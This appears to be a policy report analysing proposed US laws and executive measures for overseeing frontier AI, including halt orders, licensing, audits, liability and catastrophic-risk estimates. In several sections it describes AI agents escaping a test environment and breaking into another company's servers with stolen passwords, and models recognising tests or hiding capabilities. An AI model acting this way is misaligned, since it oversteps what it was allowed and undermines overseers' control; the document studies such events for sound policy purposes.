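No federal agency has to approve a frontier model before a company releases it. In his executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, President Trump told agencies to design a voluntary testing arrangement. The National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models have advanced enough hacking abilities to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners.

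The executive order binds federal agencies but puts no duty on AI companies. It states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or "preclearance". The government finalised the testing framework in August but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Legislators therefore could not publicly check what the government tested for or how it would respond to a bad result.

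Even with full cooperation, this arrangement would have been a poor safeguard against the July attack. The NSA's threshold concerns how well a model can hack, not whether it would hack without permission. The 30 days also lead up to a planned release, so they would not apply to a model that a company keeps for its own research. The order tells prosecutors to prioritise cases against people who use AI agents to break into computers, but prosecutors in a case over the July attack could face the problem of proving intent that Ohm described.

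### Auditors by 31 December

The White House's other main arrangement is an accord that Trump signed on 29 September with the heads or founders of AI companies. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that the companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to read the auditor's findings. The accord leaves open whether to make these steps law later. The companies had already taken or promised some of them.

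The accord includes protections against unintended system access, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). These protections directly concern power-seeking, though not by name. The July agents would have failed any sensible version of that standard.

In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of the Super Intelligence (SI) Force, a new task force. Gold (2026) reports in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that it adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days to answer questions about how the government should handle AI. That period ends on 12 February 2027 if counted from 15 October. The task force has also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers that will cover "model control and accountability".

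On 3 December the SI Force and six companies agreed on the first deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that by 31 December, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic will each hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical controls. They will have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January, and aim to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance by then.

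These deadlines come from an agreement, not a law. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, because no date has been set for finishing the audit. Readers may also expect more from the word "auditor" than the accord provides. A financial auditor checks a company's accounts against standards that someone else wrote, but these auditors will start before the companies must have their own minimum standards in place.

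The promises could still have some legal effect. Under consumer-protection law, the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives its customers, so a false public claim to have passed an audit could be costly. The company would be punished for the false claim rather than for an unsafe model. Neither the June order nor the accord provides a penalty for a company that ignores the SI Force's demand to disclose incidents.

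The government's AI testers may be less independent than their position suggests. They work at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a division of the Commerce Department. Its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). The president, who has promised never to "stifle the growth" of AI, has an interest in what those officials find, and no public rule requires them to publish an unwelcome result.

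## Powers proposed in the US Congress

Members of Congress have proposed powers over AI that range from reading companies' incident reports to banning superintelligence. None is law yet. Sponsors would have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Most sponsors are Democrats, whose party will then control Congress, but President Trump could veto what they pass.

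*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) identifies three serious bills on frontier AI: a revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft of the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Other members of Congress have proposed compulsory testing, an emergency off switch and an outright ban.

| Proposal | What triggers its strongest power | Who decides | Status in early December 2026 |
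|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July version | An imminent catastrophe | Commerce Secretary | Introduced 23 July, since revised |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | A dangerous model | Commerce Department | No Republican sponsor |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | A plan to sell a model above a computing threshold | Energy Department | Not law |
| MONITOR Act | A plan to release an advanced model | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Introduced |
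| SAFE AI Act | A plan to use or release a model, or growth in abilities | Commerce Department | Draft text released 2 December |
| AI Kill Switch Act | An emergency involving possible catastrophic harm | Homeland Security Secretary | Introduced 23 July |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Building superintelligence | Congress, in the law itself | Introduced |

### Reports and audits

The least restrictive proposal is the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, it would direct the Commerce Department's AI testing centre to track how much of the research that produces later models is done by AI systems. Tracking would not slow AI research, but a later law limiting its pace would need the measurements.

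The FRONTIER Act goes further. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the first version with four colleagues from both parties (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, 2026). It came out of a much longer discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. The draft became a bill in seven weeks, which the blog post *Congress moves at tech pace* calls fast for Congress on any subject.

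The July text of the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as California's. A large developer would have to publish a safety framework, follow it, and pay an outside auditor to check every year that it had done so. The auditor's fee could not depend on the result. Because the audit would check a company only against its own framework, a company whose framework required very little could pass.

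The bill therefore adds a second check for companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. Each would have to hire a government-licensed "independent verification organisation" to judge whether the company's precautions are good enough. The verifier would report to the government and the company at the same time, at least every six months, so the company could not ask for the report to be softened first.

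Under the bill, precautions are good enough if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a company expects $200 billion in benefits from a model and puts the chance of a $1 trillion disaster at 10%. The expected loss is $100 billion, so the model passes. If the chance is really 30%, the expected loss is $300 billion and the model fails. There is no accepted method for choosing between 10% and 30%, and the company has a reason to estimate the benefits high and the risk low.

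The bill's rule on reporting incidents is stronger than California's. A developer would have 72 hours to report once it had good reason to believe that a "critical safety incident" had happened, and loss of control counts as one even if nobody is hurt. OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, so its report would have been due on 23 July, the day the sponsors introduced the bill. However, the bill doesn't define loss of control, so OpenAI could have argued that it had not lost control of agents it could still switch off. A developer that failed to report could be fined up to $1 million a day.

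The computing threshold has the same weakness as Europe's, and the bill allows officials to raise it but not to lower it as training becomes more efficient. The bill's requirements would also take effect slowly. Companies would have a year after enactment to publish their frameworks. The government would have six months to write the rules for licensing verifiers, and companies would not have to hire one until a year after the government had licensed the first verifier able to take on a client.

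### The quarrel over state laws

The July version would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the clause's targets. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favours the bill, says it would take precedence over *new* state laws. SB 53 was already in force in July, so courts might have had to decide whether its duties counted as new.

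California would have lost less than it might seem, because the bill repeats SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word and requires regular summaries of risks from internal use. The greater loss would have come after the next incident, when states could not have acted on what they learned from it. States would have kept their general laws, their rules on how people use AI and their protections for children.

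The earlier draft would have overridden far more state law. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but judged it worse than nothing as written because of its effect on state laws. In *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Stan (2026) reported that a Senate draft in September also combined a power to block unsafe models with an override of state laws.

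The politics had changed by December, and none of the three main bills overrides stronger state laws. Companies will object that they could face federal rules and several sets of state rules at once, and filing duplicate reports with different offices does take up safety staff's time. But this approach still has some Republican support. Celeste Maloy of Utah, a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, praises it for leaving room for her state's own safeguards.

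Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not signed on to it, though Trahan told Hashim and colleagues' publication that the two are still talking. At least one company, Anthropic, has offered legislators something weaker. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that a leaked draft the company had been circulating could make it legally harder than it is today to stop the release of a dangerous model.

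### Approval before release

A licensing system would require a company to get permission before it acts, rather than report to officials afterwards. Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, proposes such a system for advanced models in his MONITOR Act. Independent verification organisations would evaluate each model, and the company could not release it without approval.

In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) compared AI to social media, which he thinks Congress wrongly left to regulate itself. He also called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising ideas he had heard. Hashim and colleagues think his bill would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach, though testing is voluntary at present.

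Hawley and Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would make developers above a computing threshold submit their models to the Energy Department for testing before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The choice of department is notable given Hawley's distrust of agencies captured by industry. An existing department with other work might be harder to capture than a new one that handles only AI, but it would still have to hire people who understand frontier models, most of whom work for the companies.

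Staff shortages could undermine any system of approval. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on an earlier blueprint, says a release requirement works only to the extent that the agency has the staff and tools to keep up with every new model. An agency that falls behind must either delay harmless products or approve models it has barely examined. The institute adds that because there are only about five frontier companies, government testers might be faster and more independent than a new private inspection industry. This is an argument against the verifiers in both MONITOR and FRONTIER.

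Even a well-staffed agency can judge a model only by the behaviour it observes, and models now often recognise when they are being tested. A requirement for approval before release also would not cover models that a company uses only in its own research, so OpenAI would not have needed a licence for the model behind most of the July attack.

### Government evaluators and limits on growth

The SAFE AI Act would close that gap by putting government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use and before release. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer wrote the act with Maloy. They published an outline in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) in November, and Targeted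 News Service carried Beyer's announcement of the draft text on 2 December.

Evaluators who work inside an AI company can see failed experiments, ignored alarms and versions of a model that customers never get. But working with the same engineers every day can lead evaluators to adopt the engineers' views, and the government that employs them can also put pressure on them. They would need some protection from both the company and the government.

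The draft's most unusual provision would let regulators make a company "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into developing its models. They could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues say regulators could use these powers to ban fully automated AI research, which makes the draft the first bill to deal directly with recursive self-improvement.

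A limit on models' abilities is difficult to enforce. For example, a rule might say that the time horizon of a company's best model may no more than double in a year. At the pace METR measured, a company would reach that limit in under four months. A company also can't be sure what a model can do until after training it, so it might break the rule before anyone knew.

Limits on inputs are easier to check in advance. Kokotajlo, for example, suggests that companies spend only a tenth of their computing power on AI research, which an inspector could check against data centre records. The limit would work less well if researchers found ways to get more from the same chips. It would also need a careful definition of "AI research", because companies could relabel some of it as work for customers.

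The oversight requirement has a similar weakness. A company could appoint one employee to approve several thousand changes a day and call this human oversight. Regulators would have to say what the employee must be able to understand and refuse.

Most of the draft would take effect 18 months after it became law, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halt orders almost immediately. If METR's trend continued, time horizons would double five times in those 18 months, a 32-fold increase. Some delay is hard to avoid, since the government must first recruit evaluators and write standards. Congress could shorten the wait for the parts that need little preparation, such as incident reports.

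### Halt orders

Two of the July bills include an emergency power to stop a model. One is the AI Kill Switch Act from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, described in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. It would also require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical means to throttle, suspend or shut them down. Without that requirement, a company might be unable to carry out the order.

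The sponsors' announcement says the order would apply to a system that "can cause catastrophic harm". On its own, that phrase could cover any model that is good enough at hacking, even one that has caused no harm. But Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the power is for certain emergencies.

The Secretary's power to intervene would depend heavily on how officials applied the bill's term "loss-of-control scenario". If it included every agent that got round its restrictions, the Secretary could intervene in a case like July's, but also in many trivial ones. If it required control to be almost impossible to regain, as the *International AI Safety Report* does, the Secretary could act only at about the time the company could no longer carry out an order. A useful threshold has to fall between the two, when the company can still shut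 the system down.

The July FRONTIER Act is more exact about what triggers an order and what happens next. To issue one, the Commerce Secretary must find an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a present or impending risk of harm on the scale that SB 53 covers. The power covers models in development and internal use. The Secretary can restrict particular users or purposes instead of shutting down the whole model, which matters if hospitals or banks depend on it.

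An order would go through these steps:

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order on a preliminary judgement. The company first gets a chance to respond and fix the problem, unless there is no time.
2. The company has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to decide. The Secretary must show that the evidence supports the order.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. The Secretary can replace it with a final order lasting 90 days, and can renew that only on a new finding.
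4. The company can challenge a final order in a federal court in Washington.

Violating an order would carry a fine of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to 10 years. For a company with $10 billion in yearly sales, the maximum fine is a little over a third of its daily sales. A company might pay that to keep a profitable model running, so the threat of prison is probably the stronger deterrent.

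An administration could abuse halt orders to threaten a company that had criticised it or to favour a competitor. Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, warn that it is still dangerously unclear who would use such powers, what they would shut off and when this would be justified. The FRONTIER Act addresses some of these concerns with deadlines, written reasons and a copy of every order to Congress within three days. But courts could hear only constitutional challenges to a provisional order until a final order replaced it. A full 45-day shutdown would cost the same $10 billion company about $1.2 billion in sales, so it might give in to an improper demand to avoid one.

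The two bills would also conflict. The FRONTIER Act would allow any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through the act's own procedure. It would invalidate powers under other laws unless those laws expressly refer to the act. If Congress passed both bills unchanged, a company could argue that a shutdown order from Homeland Security had no legal force.

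Neither power reaches every copy of a model. An order under the FRONTIER Act binds the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them. It also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. But it would not bind a stranger who had already downloaded the weights, and a foreign thief would ignore it. For models with public weights, the government can therefore act effectively only before publication.

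### A ban on superintelligence

Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat in the House, have introduced legislation to ban artificial superintelligence and temporarily pause the development of advanced AI. This proposal goes the furthest because companies could not earn permission by passing a test. In a September poll that Klaassen and Frazier cite, half of US adults said that AI development should be paused.

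The case for a ban is strongest if no other measure would control superintelligence. Halt orders and lawsuits work only if people are still in charge once it exists, and licences work only if an examiner can tell a safe system from one that is pretending to be safe. Anyone who doubts both conditions has good reason to prefer that nobody builds superintelligence, but those who expect companies to solve these problems along the way will object that a ban would delay medicines and other benefits.

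Enforcing a ban on superintelligence depends on how the law defines what is banned. If the law prohibits only superintelligence, a prosecutor can prove a violation only after somebody has built it, when punishment may be useless. The law must therefore restrict something earlier that inspectors can observe, such as very large training runs or fully automated AI research. Setting the limit early would stop some work that would never have led to superintelligence, but setting it late might miss work that does. The pause would be easier to enforce in this respect, because inspectors can check whether a data centre is training a large model without agreeing on what the model might become.

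A ban would also bind only people whom American law can reach, which brings in the problem of competition with China.

### Liability as an alternative

Liability would let companies make their own decisions but require them to pay for the harm they cause. A court would decide each case after someone had been harmed, so no official would have to predict which models are dangerous or delay those that are not. Companies know more about their models than any regulator does, and the prospect of paying large damages would give them a reason to use that knowledge.

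Criminal law is a poor substitute because human intent can be hard to prove, a problem Paul Ohm raised with senators. An AI model can't go to prison, and prosecutors may find nobody at the company who intended the crime. The SAFE AI Act would address this gap through civil law by making developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

The outcome of a lawsuit would depend on the liability standard. In a negligence case, Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI was careless. It could point to the June alarm, which OpenAI's staff did not consider a reason to stop the test. OpenAI could answer that nobody had foreseen an attack on another company, but that argument would not matter under strict liability.

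Victims also have to find out what happened. Hugging Face detected an intruder in July but did not know whose it was, and the best evidence of how the attack began was in OpenAI's transcripts. A smaller company might never identify the culprit. Liability therefore works better alongside compulsory reporting than in place of it. Unless the law also requires companies to keep records, liability gives them a reason to write less down.

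The Institute for Security and Technology sees liability for severe harms as the way to give other duties consequences, but warns that courts would need a much more specific standard than a broad principle. The July FRONTIER Act would exempt licensed verifiers from most liability. Victims could still sue a developer under general state law, but a verifier that carelessly approved a disastrous model would be immune. Only people seriously injured by a verifier's wilful misconduct, or those acting for the injured or dead, could sue it. The sponsors may have feared that no firm would otherwise take the work. The main penalty for a bad verifier would be losing its licence.

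### An agent gets out at midnight

Suppose all these powers except the ban were in force. An agent running on an unreleased model escapes its test environment and uses stolen passwords to enter another company's servers, but nobody is hurt.

| Power | First hour | First day | First month |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own off switch | Stops the agent, if someone notices | Keeps it off while staff investigate | Stays on or off as the company chooses |
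| Incident report | Not yet due | Due to the police if lives are at imminent risk | Due to the government 72 hours after the company has good reason to believe it lost control |
| Halt order | Possible on paper | Possible, if the danger is great enough | Hearing, then perhaps a final order |
| Approval before release | No effect | No effect | Could block a later release |
| Evaluators inside the company | Might notice | Can examine the logs | Can test the model again |
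| Liability | No effect | No effect | The victim can sue |

In the first hour, only the company is likely to be fast enough. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an internal instruction to halt. It is therefore reasonable to require a leading developer by law to keep a working off switch. But the 35 seconds start when somebody gives the instruction. In July, OpenAI took nine days from when the agents first controlled a Hugging Face server to discover that the intruders were its own. The evaluators might shorten that time if someone is monitoring overnight.

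By the end of the first day, officials may know enough to consider an order. Under the FRONTIER Act, they would have to decide whether a break-in that had hurt nobody threatened 50 people or $1 billion in property. It could if the servers belonged to a hospital group or a power company, but probably would not if the agent was looking for test answers. The Homeland Security power might be easier to use, depending on how its trigger is interpreted. If the company had already stopped the agent, an order would mainly prevent a premature restart.

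Stopping the model would not undo what it had done, and it might have left behind administrator accounts, as the July agents did. Staff at both companies would have to change passwords, close accounts and search for copies of the model, but the victim can start only once someone tells it what happened. Under the FRONTIER Act, the incident report goes to the government, and the Act has no provision for warning the victim.

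Over the following month, the company would want to resume work. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access, so a leading company can stop its most valuable research for 11 days and recover. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access and requires a review before staff can use a research model. These checks resemble those the SAFE AI Act would impose, but OpenAI decides for itself whether it has passed them.

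If the Commerce Secretary had issued a provisional order on the first day, it could still be in force on the thirtieth. By then, the company might be waiting for the result of its hearing, and Congress would have had a copy of the order for weeks. The licensing agency would have nothing to decide unless the company applied to release the model. The victim's lawyers could have filed a claim, but a judgment might take years.

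## How to weigh a severe and uncertain risk

Halt orders, licences and government evaluators all cost money and can delay useful work. Whether they are worth it depends partly on how likely a catastrophe is, and published estimates range from well under 1% to more than half. Legislators can't avoid this uncertainty by waiting for experts to agree, because voting against a bill also means acting on a guess about the risk.

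### Carlsmith's six steps

Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published one of the most carefully explained estimates in April 2021. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* divides the path to catastrophe into six steps, all of which would have to happen by 2070. The probability of each step assumes that the earlier ones have happened.

| Step | Probability | Why it might not happen |
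|---|---|---|
| 1. Companies can affordably build AI that beats the best humans at tasks that bring power, makes plans and understands how power works | 65% | Progress may take longer |
| 2. They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | Collections of specialised tools may do the work instead |
| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | Training against visible power-seeking may work, and tests may reveal many of the remaining problems |
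| 4. Some of these systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Smaller accidents may prompt people to act first |
| 5. The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | The world may pull itself together after the damage in step 4 |
| 6. That outcome destroys most of humanity's potential | 95% | A future run by AI might still turn out to be valuable |

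The chance of all six is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 5%. Carlsmith thought he should perhaps add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that happened in some other way. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

His 5% estimate came with caveats that people who quote it tend to leave out. Using low and high values for every step, he got results from about 1% to about 40%. His own best guess moved between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood. Most of the people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it. He also knew that a long chain of steps can make the estimate too low, because people hesitate to call any single step nearly certain.

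The first two steps look much more likely now than they did in 2021. Companies sell agents that plan and act, and the best models outperform leading experts in parts of mathematics and programming. Treating steps 1 and 2 as certain and keeping Carlsmith's other figures gives 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 10%.

The estimates for the later steps are harder to update. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which examined claims close to Carlsmith's, found no public example of a misaligned AI system seeking power. The Hugging Face attack is now at least a partial example. But Carlsmith expected a good number of such warnings before any trillion-dollar disaster, and he put step 4 at 65% rather than higher partly because people might respond to them. So the attack raises the estimate if governments and companies ignore it, and may lower it if they respond.

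### Why the estimates disagree

Disagreements over individual steps multiply, so two people can differ far more about the overall risk than about any one step. Suppose both accept steps 1 and 2 as certain and agree on step 6. A sceptic gives steps 3, 4 and 5 probabilities of 10%, 30% and 10%, which makes the overall risk about 0.3%. A pessimist gives them 80%, 90% and 80%, which makes it about 55%. The totals differ by a factor of nearly 200, though none of the individual estimates is outlandish. A committee will learn more by asking a witness which step they doubt than by asking for the total.

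The wording of a question also affects the estimates people give. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. The median answer was 5% when the question was whether AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and 10% when it was whether human inability to control AI would cause the same thing. A disaster with one specific cause can't be more likely than the disaster from any cause, so the more vivid description probably raised some researchers' estimates.

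Forecasters with different backgrounds also begin with different assumptions. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with excellent records at predicting political and economic events). The median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. Months of argument hardly narrowed the gap. Superforecasters tend to begin with how often something has happened before, and humanity has never gone extinct. Carlsmith had some of the same doubt about his own scenario, which struck him as "a very specific way things could go".

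The superforecasters were too cautious about AI progress. They gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the AI experts gave 8.6%. It happened in July 2025. A forecaster who misjudges the speed of AI progress may still be right about its danger, but one who expected slow progress had less reason to think hard about the consequences of fast progress.

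Estimates from 2026 often describe different events. Alex Turner's "roughly one in three" was the chance of an AI takeover, while Jacob Coxon's "more likely than not" was the chance of losing control if nobody changes course. Neither is an estimate of extinction, and averaging them with Carlsmith's would mix the chance of an event with the chance of one of its possible results.

Nobody can check these numbers the way they could check a weather forecaster's. If a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain on 100 days and it rains on about 30 of them, the forecaster is good at the job. Human extinction can happen only once, so there is no similar record to test these numbers against.

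### A low risk that depends on weak models

Company risk assessments address the narrower question of whether existing models could cause a catastrophe. In its second assessment, covering February to July 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the danger posed by misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

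The rating rests on a chain of claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic judges that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. It also considers it very unlikely that a model has a severe, undetected misalignment that affects everything it does. If a model did have one, Anthropic thinks its defences would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The company is relying more on its models being unable or unwilling to do great harm than on its ability to stop them.

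In an outside review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) broadly accepted Anthropic's conclusion. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. But the reviewers called the assessment "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

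The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the document, and the company could veto publication or remove any part. It removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions in response to its comments.

If current AI models are safe only because their abilities are limited, that is a good reason to allow their use now, but not to stop developing safeguards for more capable models. METR's verdict concerns models from July, and time horizons are doubling every few months. Anthropic lists the possibility that the relevant abilities "might change suddenly with scale" among the limitations of its assessment.

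Anthropic's assessment of automated AI research has a similar problem. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. By then, Anthropic's best task-based tests had saturated, meaning models scored so close to the maximum that the results could no longer distinguish a strong model from a stronger one.

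### A cost-benefit example

About 340 million people live in the United States. Suppose there is a 1% chance that AI kills all of them, and a law would cut that chance by a tenth, from 1% to 0.9%. The expected number of lives saved is 340 million × 0.01 × 0.1, or 340,000. If the chance is only 0.001% and the law still cuts it by a tenth, the expected number is 340.

Federal agencies routinely put a money value on preventing a death so that they can compare, say, a safer road junction with its price. At a round $10 million, which is close to the figures they use, the results are:

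| Chance of catastrophe | Expected lives saved | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 340,000 | $3.4 trillion |
| 0.1% | 34,000 | $340 billion |
| 0.001% | 340 | $3.4 billion |

A law that cost the country $20 billion would be well worth the money in the top two rows but not in the bottom one. The break-even point is a risk of about 0.006%, or 1 in 17,000. Many people can say whether they think the risk is above that level even if they can't say whether it is 1% or 10%, so the break-even question is often easier to answer.

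The example is much less reliable than it looks, because the "tenth" is as much a guess as the 1%. Nobody has measured how far an audit or a licence reduces the chance of losing control of AI. If the law cuts the risk by only a thousandth, the break-even point rises to about 0.6%, above the superforecasters' median. Debates about AI bills focus heavily on how likely disaster is and far too little on how much the bill would help.

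A risk still counts when its probability is uncertain. Someone who thinks that 1% and 0.001% are equally likely to be right should expect the law to save about 170,000 lives, almost all of it because of the 1% estimate. This reasoning seems to let anyone who can imagine a big enough disaster demand any amount of money. The sensible safeguard is to ask for a mechanism and some evidence before giving an estimate any weight, and loss of control of AI now has some of both.

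The sum also leaves out most of what people care about. It includes only Americans, although such a catastrophe would threaten about 8 billion people, and it gives no value to the generations who would never be born. It would show no loss if everyone survived but machines held power permanently.

An estimate of the lives a law would save leaves out the benefits the law would delay. If AI would soon produce treatments that save 50,000 Americans a year, a law that held them up for a year would lead to 50,000 deaths that the treatments would have prevented. That delay would be justified if the law saved 340,000 lives in expectation, but would do far more harm than good if it saved only 340. A narrower law might avoid this trade-off, since AI agents can help design drugs without controlling a company's whole computing system.

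Legislators have a reason to lean towards caution, because Congress can repeal a bad law but nobody can reverse an extinction. That reason is weaker than it sounds, since people come to defend agencies and licences once they exist, and a government that has gained the power to decide which software people may use might not give it back.

### How much evidence to wait for

The *International AI Safety Report* calls the central difficulty an "evidence dilemma". If governments act early, they may impose rules that prove useless or harmful. If they wait for strong evidence, AI may already have caused the harm they wanted to prevent. One Giant Leap's *The AI evidence dilemma*, a summary of the report, adds that tests before release often fail to predict how a system behaves once millions of people use it. Waiting for better test results may therefore not resolve the dilemma.

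Demanding strong proof can also be a tactic to delay regulation. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), by Stephen Casper and his co-authors, recalls that tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil-fuel companies in the 1980s called for more evidence for this reason. The paper doesn't dispute that policy should follow evidence, but it argues that a very high standard of proof systematically neglects risks that are hard to study, and that companies may control the access others need to study them. The July attack fits this worry well, since a legislator who insisted on knowing exactly why the agents attacked would be waiting for access that only OpenAI could grant.

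Casper and his co-authors conclude that the first laws should aim to produce evidence, for example by making companies document their systems and report incidents. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who are sceptical of drastic regulation, come close to agreeing. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes reducing uncertainty "a first-rate policy goal".

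Legislators can require stronger evidence for more burdensome measures. Police can question someone on a hunch, but they need a good reason to search a house, and a court needs much more to send someone to prison. Similarly, a single serious break-in is enough to justify compulsory incident reports, which are cheap and easy to repeal, but a national ban on a kind of research needs a far stronger case. Supporters of a ban will object that the proof might arrive only with the disaster, and they could be right about the fastest scenarios. But a legislature that accepted this argument for one danger would need to explain why it did not apply to every other danger that might strike without warning.

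### Rules that wait for a danger sign

One way to reduce the conflict is a conditional rule, which binds a company only when a stated danger sign appears. Flood barriers work this way. Ships pass freely on most days, and the gates close when the forecast tide exceeds a fixed height. People who think AI is harmless should expect a conditional rule to burden companies very little, because they expect the danger sign never to appear, and people who are worried get protection in the circumstances that worry them.

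The rule's trigger has to come well before an AI system becomes impossible to shut down. It might be an agent gaining administrator control over a system without permission. That happened at OpenAI in June, about two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. If a rule had then required OpenAI to stop the tests until outsiders had checked the repairs, the attack would probably not have happened when it did.

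Companies have already tried conditional rules, and the results show where such rules fail. Anthropic set an early-warning threshold for automated research but could not agree with METR on whether its July models had crossed it. Anthropic had also updated the threshold since its previous assessment. According to a list of criticisms discussed in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the latest version of Anthropic's safety policy dropped the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it could not show that a model was safe enough. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

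Flexibility is reasonable for a company that is still learning, but it defeats the purpose of a promise about what the company will do under pressure. A legal trigger would be harder to change. Someone other than the company should decide whether a model has met it, using incidents in real use as well as test results. A saturated test should count as a reason for concern, since it can no longer show that a model is below the threshold.

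Conditional rules also need preparation. If a government writes "stop if X happens" but hires nobody who can recognise X, it will have to decide whether to stop when X may already be happening.

### The case against strong intervention

Kapoor and Narayanan make the fullest case for restraint. They expect AI to spread through society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to change how they work. They also doubt that people would hand important decisions to a system that had not first proved reliable in less important ones. If they are right, society will have many chances to notice and correct mistakes, and drastic measures designed for superintelligence would make things worse.

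Their doubt about misalignment now looks weaker than the rest of their argument. The July agents accessed Hugging Face's servers without authorization, and slow adoption of AI by hospitals and banks would not have stopped them.

Their argument about government power is stronger. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* lists three features that make an intervention extraordinary: it acts on harms that have not yet happened, it restricts people who are not directly responsible for them, and it bypasses the normal lawmaking process. The more of these features an intervention has, the better its justification must be.

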